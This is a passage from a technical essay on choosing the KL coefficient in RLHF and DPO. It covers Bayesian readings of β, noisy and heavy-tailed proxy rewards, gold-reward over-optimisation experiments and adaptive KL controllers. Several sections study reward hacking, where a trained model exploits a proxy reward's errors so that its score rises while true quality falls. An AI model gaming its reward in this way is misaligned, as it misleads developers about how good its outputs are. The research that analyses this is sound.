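Since J(π) = β·[log Z − KL(π‖π*)], a model's KL divergence from the posterior π* equals its shortfall from the maximum J, divided by β. A shortfall of 0.1 reward points means a divergence of 0.1 nats at β = 1, 1 nat at β = 0.1, and 100 nats at β = 0.001. With a small coefficient, a model can therefore still be far from its target when its training curve looks almost flat.

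### What does β mean in a run that stops early?

Adding the penalty to the idealised update shows how long the target takes to reach. Each step now multiplies a response's probability by exp(s·(r − β·log(π/π_ref))). If the current model is the posterior at λ_t, its log-ratio is λ_t·r minus a constant, so the next model is also a posterior, with

λ_{t+1} = (1 − s·β)·λ_t + s.

Starting from the reference model, where λ is 0, this gives

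λ_t = (1 − (1 − s·β)^t)/β.

The limit is 1/β, as expected, and the model covers about 63% of the distance to it in 1/(s·β) steps. With s = 0.01, that is 1,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 100,000 at β = 0.001. The table shows how far this training would get in 1,000 steps.

| β | Target λ | λ after 1,000 steps | Coefficient whose posterior the model matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
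| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.105 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 0.1005 |
| 0 | unlimited | 10 | 0.1 |

On the evidence reading, cutting β from 0.01 to 0.001 would make each reward point count for ten times as many nats. In this run it makes less than 5% difference, because the step size s and the number of steps t determine nearly all of the update. Setting β to zero therefore gives a finite update of s·t nats per reward point, rather than the unlimited update the evidence reading implies, and doubling the number of steps doubles the weight of the evidence.

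Korbak and colleagues separate defining the posterior that expresses the desired behaviour from finding a model that approximates it. The coefficient β helps define the posterior, while the learning rate and length of training affect how well the model approximates it. This separation holds if the run converges. If it stops early, the learning rate and length of training also determine how far the reward moves the model from the prior, so reporting β alone does not describe the update.

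Real runs are also less orderly than the idealised one. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL over the course of training and finds that ordinary RLHF traces a hook, because the KL rises too far and then falls as training converges. A rule that stops training when the KL first reaches a chosen value could therefore stop it too early. The paper's own method, ABC, had more reward at almost every KL and followed a smoother path. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the KL rose steadily throughout their reinforcement learning runs, so the hook is not universal.

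Comparing finished runs does not remove the irregularity. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* varied the KL coefficient and plotted each model's final reward against its final KL. Reward did not rise consistently with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training. The target posterior cannot be the cause, because its reward and KL both increase whenever β falls.

### A model that cannot represent its target

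More training will not reach the posterior if no setting of the network's weights produces it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may be unable to represent the posterior. The target of training is then the representable model with the highest J, which can be very different from the posterior when β is small.

Dymetman gives an example with five answers, three correct and two incorrect. Model P passes 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly the same proportions as the reference model. Model Q passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. Q has the higher J when β is below about 0.064, because its 0.05 advantage in pass rate then outweighs the penalty on its extra 0.78 nats. If a network could produce only these two models, lowering β past that point would switch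 it from P to Q, although the posterior keeps the correct answers in their original proportions at every β.

A second experiment reproduces this in a tiny language model with a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. Every response is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible sequences. A checker passes the nine whose first and last tokens match, such as 0-2-0. The reference model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, and about 35% of its responses pass. The model in training is a bigram model, which conditions each token only on the previous one. It has no access to the first token when it generates the third, so it cannot represent the posterior.

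Dymetman computed J and its gradient exactly by listing all 27 sequences, and trained the bigram model from the reference model at a range of coefficients. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and its maximum here is log 27 = 3.3 nats. The model's entropy started at about 3.1 nats.

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 0-0-0 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
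| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0-0-0 (63%), 1-1-1 (20%), 2-2-2 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0-0-0 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0-0-0 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0-0-0 (99.6%) |

As β falls, the posterior approaches the reference model with its failing sequences removed, which has an entropy of about 2.0. The trained model ended with almost no entropy. During training, it first moved closer to this filtered model as it stopped producing sequences that fail, then moved away as it concentrated on fewer and fewer that pass. By the end, its total variation distance from the filtered model (the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other) was about 0.67. Dymetman found another bigram model with a distance of about 0.37. The collapse also occurred with other randomly generated reference models.

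Dymetman attributes the collapse to the bigram model's limits, which do explain most of it. Once the second token is fixed, a bigram model's third token does not depend on the first. A bigram model that always passes must therefore pair each middle token with a single first token, so it can generate at most three different sequences. Such a model cannot have both variety and a high pass rate. The bigram model that best covers the filtered model, measured by the KL divergence in the opposite direction, passes only 39% of the time.

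Unlike the earlier stages, the last one, from three sequences to one, happens because gradient ascent missed a model with a higher J. The sequences 0-0-0, 1-1-1 and 2-2-2 make up about half of the filtered model's output, or roughly 18% of the reference model's. A bigram model that writes only these three, in their reference proportions, always passes and has a KL of −log 0.18, or about 1.7 nats. A model that writes only 0-0-0 also always passes, but its KL is larger because 0-0-0 alone is less probable under the reference model than the three together. The three-sequence model therefore has a higher J at every positive β.

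Dymetman reports the same kind of failure in a model that looks at both previous tokens and can represent the target exactly. When training started from the reference model with a small β, the initial gradient towards passing was so steep that the model collapsed before it got near the target. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

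## How strongly should the reward move the prior?

Better training brings a model closer to the posterior for the β its developer picked, but it doesn't show whether that β was a good choice. That depends on what the reward measures.

If the reward is the log-probability of an event given the response, and that probability is accurate, Bayes' rule fixes β at 1. The classifier gave two texts a 90% and a 10% chance of being inoffensive, so at β = 1 it multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 9. If the classifier is overconfident and the true chances are 70% and 30%, the correct factor is 7/3, or about 2.3, which a β of 2.6 would produce. So a developer who doubts the model behind the reward has a reason to change β even when the reward is already in nats.

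Statisticians have this problem with any likelihood that is wrong in some respect. A common remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power, which corresponds to 1/β here. The power is called the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the step size in training. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, cite about ten papers that use a power in this way. In one of them, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed that ordinary Bayesian inference can be inconsistent when a linear model does not match the real source of the data, meaning that more data need not bring the posterior to the best available answer.

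### Updating on a score

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, went further and replaced the likelihood with a loss that measures how badly each possible value of an unknown quantity fits the data. They require that updating on two observations one after the other gives the same result as updating on both at once, and they prove that this forces the penalty for leaving the prior to be a KL divergence. The updated distribution is then proportional to the prior times exp(−w·loss), where w is a positive weight. This distribution minimises w times the average loss plus the KL divergence from the prior.

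This is the RLHF objective when the response is the unknown quantity, −r is the loss and 1/β is the weight. The result therefore gives a reason to use the KL divergence rather than another measure of distance. It doesn't determine the weight, because multiplying a loss by any positive constant gives an equally valid loss.

Statisticians disagree about whether the result should be called a posterior. Bissiri and colleagues regard it as a valid update of beliefs. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that it is a way of choosing a randomised decision rule, and that it counts as updating beliefs only when the loss is logarithmic. The second view suits RLHF, since a language model is a randomised decision rule that samples each response from a probability distribution. On that view, 1/β expresses how far a developer is willing to move from the reference model to gain a point of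 reward, and no fact about the evidence makes one value correct.

*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) sets a stricter standard. The weight should make the posterior's probabilities meaningful, so that someone who holds the posterior would be willing to bet at the odds it implies. At β = 0.02, a 70–30 split among raters produces odds that few people would bet at.

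One of the selection rules that Bissiri and colleagues offer follows from this standard. If the analyst knows by how much some particular evidence should change the odds between two particular values, that single judgment fixes w. In RLHF, a developer would pick two responses and decide what factor their reward gap should put on the odds:

β = Δr / log(factor).

Suppose the gap is 2 points, so 88% of raters prefer the better response, and the developer decides that this should multiply the odds in its favor by ten. Then β is 0.87. A developer who uses β = 0.1 has implicitly accepted a factor of about 500 million for the same pair. The rule requires a developer who can state such factors consistently. If the same developer would allow a factor of only 15 for a gap of 4 points, that pair gives a β of 1.48, and no single coefficient fits both judgments.

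Holmes and Walker propose a rule that uses data instead of judgment. They compare how much information one observation would carry on average if the model were right with how much the actual observations appear to carry, and choose the weight that makes the two equal. The measure of information they use grows with the square of the weight, so

w = √(information expected under the model / average information in the data).

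Their example uses a Poisson model, which describes counts whose variance equals their mean. They drew 1,000 counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44, far more scattered than the model predicts. With their prior, the formula gives a weight of about 0.68. The weight is above 1 when the data are less scattered than the model predicts. If the model is right, the weight approaches 1 as the sample grows.

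To use this rule in RLHF, a developer would need repeated judgments, so that their variation could be compared with a predicted amount. A reward model that gives one score per response doesn't provide this, and neither does a dataset with one label per pair. If many groups of raters judged the same pairs, the Bradley–Terry model would predict how much the share of raters preferring a given response should vary between groups. Variation beyond that, caused for example by differences in taste between groups, would justify a larger β.

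### Discounting a noisy proxy

An RLHF reward is usually a proxy, an imperfect estimate of the quality developers want. If its errors are random, the right discount on the reward follows from the Gaussian formulas for the tilted path.

Let the true reward u of a response be Gaussian with variance σ² over the reference model's responses. The reward model outputs r = u + e, where the error e is Gaussian with variance τ² and independent of u. Tilting by exp(λr) weights each response by exp(λu)·exp(λe). Because u and e are independent, the first factor changes only the distribution of u and the second only that of e. The mean of u therefore rises by λσ² and the mean of e by λτ². The KL divergence is λ²(σ² + τ²)/2.

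Now suppose that the developer would use a coefficient β if the true reward were available. The quantity to maximise is the true gain minus β times the divergence:

λσ² − β·λ²(σ² + τ²)/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ = (1/β)·σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The best inverse temperature is the undiscounted value, 1/β, multiplied by the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. When the error has the same variance as the true reward, that share is one half, so the best KL coefficient is 2β. With σ, τ and β all equal to 1, λ = 0.5 gains 0.5 points of true reward with a KL divergence of 0.25 nats, for a net benefit of 0.25. The undiscounted λ = 1 gains 1 point with a KL divergence of 1 nat, so its net benefit is zero, the same as leaving the reference model unchanged.

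The discount is a case of a more general result that Aouad and colleagues use in a proof. For any method that uses only the raters' comparisons, the average true reward equals the average of the best estimate of that reward given the comparisons. In the Gaussian case, a one-point increase in r raises the best estimate by only σ²/(σ² + τ²) of a point. A reward model that already outputs its best estimate needs no further discount. Raters' noise needs none either, because it has already shrunk the fitted score gaps. The extra factor is needed only to correct for the reward model's own errors, from limited data or poor generalisation. A developer could estimate it by scoring a sample of the reference model's responses with both the proxy and a better judge, then fitting a line that predicts the better score from the proxy.

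More comparisons make the proxy more accurate, so they should also allow a stronger update. Aouad and colleagues work out how much stronger, using a simplified model in which every response has an independent Gaussian reward. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the true gain cannot exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that any given response is a suitable answer to the prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the labels reveal nothing about the rest, and the best of n Gaussian draws is at most about σ·√(2·log n) above average. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

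This growth is very slow. If p is 1, the budget should be about 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. With a Gaussian reward normalised to a standard deviation of 1, those budgets give β = 0.28 and β = 0.20. The exact values mean little, because a real reward model generalises from rated responses to similar ones, which the simplified model rules out. But a 500-fold increase in data lowers the coefficient by only about 30%.

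They tested the prediction by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters and training proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. As they raised M from 600 to 300,000, the best true reward achievable with the smallest proxy closely followed √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to M. Because log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula. The trend held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

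### When the error has a heavy tail

Gaussian error lowers the value of the reward, but the true gain λσ² keeps rising as β shrinks, however small β gets. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a KL penalty need not protect the true reward at all, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

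The construction takes a high reward threshold t and raises the total probability of responses above it to c/t, for a constant c. These responses have rewards above t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the probability that the reference model exceeds the threshold. If P(t) fell exponentially, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t and the divergence would approach a constant. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

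Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises that chance to 10/t. With t = 1,000, the new policy produces rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred instead of one time in a billion, which raises the average reward by about 15 points for a KL of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average rises by the same 15 points for 0.0003 nats. For any positive β, a large enough t therefore makes the gain exceed the KL penalty. The normaliser Z in the posterior formula is also infinite at every positive β, which violates Bissiri and colleagues' requirement that any loss-based update have a finite normaliser.

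If the extreme rewards come from errors, the higher score does not reflect better outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true reward has a light tail, a model with near-zero KL divergence from the reference cannot have gained much true reward. A small measured KL is therefore no evidence that a high score reflects true reward.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises the true reward without limit, as in the Gaussian case. But independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail if the error only averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the error is zero except on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where it is large. Almost every response with an extremely high score then falls within that range, so pushing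 the score higher cannot raise quality by more than one standard deviation.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately Gaussian, but its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring token strings and found one that scored 2.24, against 0.33 for ordinary responses. The string is so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model and gain only about 0.02 points in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it does not rule out exploits that require less KL divergence.

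Bounding the reward removes the danger, since a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues warn that this is safe only when the true reward is not heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent whose reward doesn't count very large losses has no incentive to avoid them.

### Experiments with a gold reward

To see how β affects true quality, researchers need a measure that training does not optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised the proxy reward with reinforcement learning, and measured the results with the fixed model's score, the gold reward. As the trained model moved away from the reference, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

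Gao, Schulman and Hilton then varied the KL penalty and found that, at a given divergence from the starting model, it raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they set β to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version. This implicit limit led to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

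The fall in gold reward conflicts with the reassuring theorem, because Kwa and colleagues found that open reward models have light-tailed scores. They suggest that the error depends on the true reward, so text that the proxy overrates tends to be worse. If so, a variance-based discount is too weak at small β because it treats the errors as harmless noise.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves have the form d·(a − c·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. They peak at d = exp(a/c − 1), so the best distance is very sensitive to a/c, and a developer would have to estimate both constants for each reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve's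 typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

More recent results favour small coefficients. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write short stories. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories with readers' votes as the preference, agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used them to supply the preferences for online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps generating new pairs of stories to compare.

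Among the β values tried (0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002), the smallest did best. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which this 765-point gap means the stronger model should win about 99% of comparisons. The trend was not perfectly regular, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The proxy rating rose along with the gold rating, so the gains did not come only from exploiting the smaller judge.

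Raychev and colleagues caution against using these runs to set a safe KL limit. The recorded KL was 0.061 and 0.887 at the two peaks, but their software had smoothed the figures before saving them. Some of the saved values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. They also did not test any β below 0.002, so the best β may be lower.

The sweep is compatible with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding. A smaller β let the model move further in a short run, and the gold reward was still rising at that distance. The sweep ended at step 260, possibly before any decline. In another experiment, which used a judge that reasons before its verdict, a model's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972.

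The gold judge is also a limited stand-in for readers. It belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and may share their preferences. A different, larger model split its verdicts almost evenly between stories from the two kinds of judge-trained writer, although the gold judge clearly favoured one kind. Gold ratings can also be high when the stories have lost variety. In one run at the default β of 0.02, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. A developer who values the reference model's variety has a reason to use a larger β, and these ratings do not account for it.

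### Where more tilt starts to hurt

Along the path of posteriors, the mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance. The true reward u obeys a similar rule. As λ increases, each response's probability changes in proportion to how far its proxy reward lies above the current average, so

dE_λ[u]/dλ = Cov_λ(u, r),

the covariance between the true and proxy rewards among responses from the current posterior. While the covariance is positive, a stronger update still helps. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where the true reward peaks the hacking threshold. There the covariance is zero, and a better score no longer predicts a better response.

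The three-response example shows this if C is overrated. The prior probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the proxy rewards are still 0, 1 and 2, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5.

| β | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The covariance is zero at λ = log 6, or β = 0.56, where the posterior probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Raising λ further mostly moves probability from B to C, which has a higher score but a lower value.

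The threshold is an upper limit on the strength of the update, and the best λ is smaller if divergence is undesirable in itself. The KL grows at the rate λ·Var_λ(r), so a developer who counts each nat as a loss of β should stop increasing λ when the covariance has fallen to β·λ·Var_λ(r). In the Gaussian case the covariance is σ² and the variance is σ² + τ², which gives the noise discount again. Because this covariance never reaches zero, independent Gaussian noise produces no threshold.

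HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method, finds the threshold without training a model. It uses a single sample of the reference model's responses, scored once by the proxy and once by a better judge. It reweights the sample for different strengths and solves for the strength at which the true reward stops improving. They apply it to best-of-n and related methods, including a soft version with an inverse temperature.

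In one test, the proxy was misleading only for its top-scoring responses to a single prompt. When these were the top 5%, tuning the inverse temperature gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring response, once n reached about 50. With proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 labelled pairs, tuning recovered the peak wherever there was one. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best λ was zero.

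They also state that the true reward changes direction at most once along the path, which would make the search easy. This holds when the average true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. If that average instead fell and then recovered among the highest scores, the true reward along the path could change direction twice, and a search that stopped at the first peak would miss the second. Ziegler and colleagues found that reweighting also fails at large divergences.

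### Different weights for different evidence

A single β weights all comparisons equally, although some are more trustworthy than others. For a similar problem in statistics, *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2023) gives experimental data full weight and raises the likelihood of observational data, which are more prone to bias, to a separate power.

*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives each comparison its own β in DPO. Three commercial language models rate all 59,960 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset on the size of the difference between the responses and on their confidence that the label is right, each from 0 to 1. The product of the two ratings sets β between 0.03 and 0.3. Training then proceeds as usual. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four models. The single β is the best of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5,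 and the random schedule draws each β uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3.

| Model | Single β | Random schedule | Combined schedule | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The combined schedule, which averages all three annotators over three versions of the prompt, beat the random one on every model tested with both, so the annotations carry information. It did not beat the tuned single β on any of them. The wins on Qwen and Gemma come from picking the best of several schedules by benchmark score, which favours the method, though the single β was also picked this way from a smaller set of options.

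He and colleagues give clear, trustworthy comparisons a larger β and describe this as a stronger update. If 1/β is the weight of the evidence, a larger β means a weaker update. The two readings differ because DPO's β also contains the rater's rationality b, as Kruzhilov points out. A more reliable label has a larger b, so it should have a larger β. But a larger gap in quality should produce a larger shift in log-odds, which calls for a smaller β. Multiplying confidence by magnitude makes β increase with both.

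The effect of a larger β depends on how long training lasts, because the slope of the DPO loss, β·σ(−β·Δ), changes as the shift in log-odds Δ grows. At the start, the slope for a comparison with β = 0.3 is ten times that for one with β = 0.03. The slopes are equal once both comparisons have shifted the log-odds by about 10 nats, and at 20 nats the slope for β = 0.03 is about 14 times the larger. He and colleagues' schedule therefore emphasises the trustworthy comparisons in a short run, as they intend, but does the reverse in a long one.

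Another option is to limit how much any one comparison can contribute. With only one label per comparison, DPO has no natural stopping point, so every further pass through the data pushes Δ higher. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) connects this growth to confident mistakes. It counts the wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95% on 22,267 factual questions. Across five pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as its base version. Part of the increase comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training.

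Their remedy caps the margin that DPO can build up for each comparison, based on how uncertain the model is. This limits how many nats of evidence one label can supply. When they trained Mistral-7B for several passes, the capped version made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO (850 fewer) and kept its performance on general reasoning tests. A larger β would also have restrained the margins, but for every comparison, including those that were worth learning from.

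## What changes when a controller sets the coefficient?

Besides capping each comparison, a developer can limit the whole model by choosing a KL budget and adding a controller, a short rule in the training code that adjusts the coefficient β until the model's divergence from the reference matches the budget. Training, rather than the developer, then determines β and with it the weight of the evidence.

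### The 2019 controller

Ziegler and colleagues used a controller to bring runs with different random seeds to the same divergence, so that they could compare the models. After each update, the code computes

error = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·error).

When the measured KL is above the target, the error is positive, so β rises and the stronger penalty pulls the model back. With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Each update changes β by at most 2%, which happens when the KL is above 12 nats or below 8. At that rate β takes about 35 updates to double or halve. A run of two million episodes in batches of 1,024 has about 1,950 updates, so β can still change by many orders of magnitude.

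The team set a KL target of 6 nats when raters rewarded vivid description and 10 nats when they rewarded positive sentiment. For summaries it kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Responses in the style tasks were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token. Best-of-n sampling needs an n of about 1,100 to reach 6 nats and about 60,000 to reach 10. If the normalised rewards were Gaussian for every prompt, the posteriors at 6 and 10 nats would have coefficients of 0.29 and 0.22. The coefficient can settle at other values in a real run, since training often falls short of the posterior.

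Other projects copied the rule with small changes. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a multiplier of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which halves the time β takes to double. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β by exp(α·(KL − target)), where α sets how fast β changes. It puts limits on β itself instead of on the error, so a KL far above the target raises β much more than a KL slightly above it.

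### Why the budget determines β

A KL budget turns the penalised objective into a constrained one: maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε, where ε is the budget in nats. For any β above 0, a model within the budget satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ E_π[r] − β·(KL − ε) = J(π) + β·ε ≤ β·log Z + β·ε.

The first step holds because KL − ε is zero or negative, and the last because no model's J exceeds β·log Z. Every β therefore gives an upper limit on the reward that the budget can buy. The tightest limit comes from the β that minimises β·(log Z + ε). Differentiating with respect to β, and using the earlier formula KL = E[r]/β − log Z for the posterior, gives the slope

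ε − KL(π*‖π_ref).

The upper limit on mean reward, β·(log Z + ε), has zero slope in β when the posterior's KL equals the budget ε. The posterior's mean reward then equals that limit, so no other model within the budget has a higher mean reward. The solution is still a reward-tilted posterior, and β is a Lagrange multiplier, the number that enforces the budget.

The slope also explains how the controller adjusts β. A program minimising the limit in small steps would raise β when the KL exceeds the budget and lower it when the KL is below it. The 2019 rule does this by changing β by a percentage, and it uses the KL of the model being trained because the posterior's KL is unknown. β can therefore be interpreted as the multiplier only at the value where a run settles, and only if the model has come close to its posterior.

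Some KL budgets have no matching β. In the three-response example, the posterior is at most 2.30 nats from the reference model, so a controller with a 3-nat budget would keep shrinking β without reaching its target. Verifier rewards make this case common. If the reference model passes half the time, removing every wrong answer takes only 0.69 nats. A controller with a target of 6 nats would remove nearly all of the penalty, and the model could then use up the remaining nats by collapsing onto a few correct answers. A smaller budget avoids this, and choosing one is equivalent to choosing a pass rate.

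### The same distance for strong and weak evidence

The KL constraint does not depend on the reward, and the policy that maximises E[r] under it also maximises E[c·r] for any positive constant c. Multiplying the reward by c therefore leaves the policy unchanged and multiplies the β that enforces the budget by c. In the three-response example, a budget of 1.06 nats gives β = 0.5. Multiplying the rewards by 10, to 0, 10 and 20, gives β = 5 and the same probabilities under the same budget. A developer who sets a KL budget does not need to know whether the code normalised the reward or how long the reward model trained.

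The budget also removes informative differences in reward scale. Suppose the three rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 because raters can barely tell the responses apart and only 55% prefer C to A. At β = 1, the posterior is then 0.002 nats from the reference model, which suits such weak evidence. With a budget of 0.30 nats, β has to fall to 0.1, which gives the same posterior as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1. If the raters had clicked at random, the fitted scores would differ only through sampling error, but the model would still move the full 0.30 nats.

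A developer can recover some of this information by watching where β settles. If the reward is still in raters' log-odds, a final β as small as 0.02 is a sign that the KL budget is larger than the evidence justifies.

There is still a good argument for a KL budget. Developers use the penalty partly to keep the text in the range where the reward model is reliable, and distance from the reference model measures this more directly than the size of the score gaps does. On this reasoning, the budget reflects how far the developer trusts the reward model, while a fixed β reflects how much each point of reward should count. The two can conflict, and a developer who wants both can fix β, then stop training or strengthen the penalty if the KL passes a limit.

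The effect also depends on whether the budget applies to the average over prompts or to each prompt. With an average, all prompts share one β, so a given reward difference carries the same weight as evidence on every prompt in the run. Suppose half the prompts have Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 and half have a standard deviation of 2. An average budget of 5 nats then gives β = 0.46, and the posteriors move 0.6 nats on the first group and 9.4 on the second. A budget of 5 nats for each prompt needs β = 0.16 for the narrow rewards and 0.63 for the wide ones, so the posterior moves as far on prompts where the rewards hardly differ as on prompts where they differ a lot.

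### When the controller lags

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Sharma and colleagues compared their method, APA, with PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, combined with the 2019 controller. APA uses a fixed coefficient and trains the model's log-probabilities directly towards those of the reward-tilted posterior. In a run with a 125-million-parameter model and a starting β of 0.05, PPO's reward rose and then began to drop in the middle of training. They explain that the model had moved far from the original policy, so the KL penalty became much larger and dominated the reward. Without any KL control, PPO reached a higher reward than APA but with a much higher KL.

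Delay in the controller alone can produce this pattern, as the earlier idealised example of training with a penalty shows. Here the example uses a step size of 0.01, Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a starting β of 0.05, a target of 10 nats and one controller update per step. The values below are approximate.

| Update | β | Gain in reward (standard deviations) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
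| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.000015 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 945 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 40 |
| 1,085 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1,170 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 4 |

The KL starts at zero, so the controller cuts β by 2% at each of the first 400 updates. When the KL passes the target, there is almost no penalty left, and β needs another 450 or so updates to become large enough to stop the KL from rising. By then the KL is four times the target. β continues to rise while the KL falls back, ends up about eight times too large, and pushes the reward well below the 4.5 standard deviations possible at the target KL. A fixed β of 0.22 would have approached 10 nats steadily, without overshooting. The 2% limit prevents sudden jumps but also slows the recovery, because β rises by the same 2% whether the KL is 40 nats or 12.

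The evidence from real runs is mixed. The mid-run drop comes from one seed of one small model. Zhu and colleagues attribute PPO's occasional collapses to the controller and found them more pronounced in smaller models, but they also saw instability in PPO without the controller. With a six-billion-parameter model, PPO's KL control was slightly better than APA's.

Lambert credits 2020 work on constrained reinforcement learning with adopting the PID controller, a standard engineering remedy for a lagging controller. The PID controller responds to the current error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and the change since the last reading (derivative). The derivative term responds to a rapidly rising KL sooner than a rule that uses only the current error.

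Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, uses one to train an eight-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and object tracking. At each step the code multiplies β by

1 + 0.30·error + 0.05·(sum of errors) + 0.10·(change in error).

The target is 0.15 nats per token, or 30 nats over 200 tokens, within a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20 per token. In practice, Zhou divides the error by the target, so a reading of 0.20 gives an error of 0.33, and the proportional term alone raises β by 10%. The code has several safeguards against the problems in the table above. It limits the sum of errors to between −5 and 5, so that a long approach to the target cannot build up a very large correction, and it keeps β between 0.001 and 100. It also smooths the KL readings and omits the derivative term for the first 100 steps.

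Zhou reports that this rule settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional one. In a test over 8,000 learning steps, the median KL was 0.16 nats per token and the 95th percentile was 0.19. However, the variants compared in Zhu's and Zhou's papers differ in more than their controllers, so neither paper shows how much a better controller improves a model's final quality.

TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, still had a version of the 2019 controller in release 0.11.4. Its developers deleted it when they rewrote the library, and Lambert notes that practitioners have gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library still has a copy, *AdaptiveKLController*, in which the user sets a starting β, a target KL and a "horizon" that determines how aggressively the coefficient changes.

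### KL from which distribution?

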